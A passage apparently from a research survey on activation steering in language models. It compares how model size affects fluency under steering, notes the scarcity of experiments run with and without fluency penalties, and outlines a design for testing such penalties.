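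Results differ on whether larger models tolerate steering better. Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent at strengths that made smaller models incoherent. But Deshpande and colleagues found a better overall balance in the 7B model than in the 32B one, though they tested only that pair, so their result may not generalise. In Macocco and colleagues' tests, larger models wrote more fluently but showed less of the concept.

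### Few sweeps compare steering with and without a penalty

The sweeps above show how fluency falls as unpenalized steering gets stronger. Measuring how much a penalty helps requires running the same sweep with and without it, and very few such experiments exist.

KL-then-steer comes closest to a test of fluency at increasing strengths with and without a penalty. Stickland and colleagues tested the same vectors at several strengths on a model before and after training with a KL loss, but they measured the quality of answers instead of fluency. The experiments with Plug and Play Language Models varied the step size only with the KL penalty on, and Entesari and colleagues compared several penalties at one setting each. *A Coin Flip Per Token* includes sweeps of α on two models and a separate test with and without its three guards, but the guards are corrections, not terms in a loss. The diffusion-model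 correction has full curves with and without it, but it isn't a penalty either.

To test a fluency penalty convincingly, researchers would need to vary both the penalty's weight and the steering strength, generate several hundred tokens per response, and rate concept, coherence and relevance separately. They could then use the score from *Steering at the Source* to compare how much control each weight allows at an acceptable level of coherence. They would also need to count repeated words and check for invented facts, because a single measure of fluency would miss either the repetition or the inventions.
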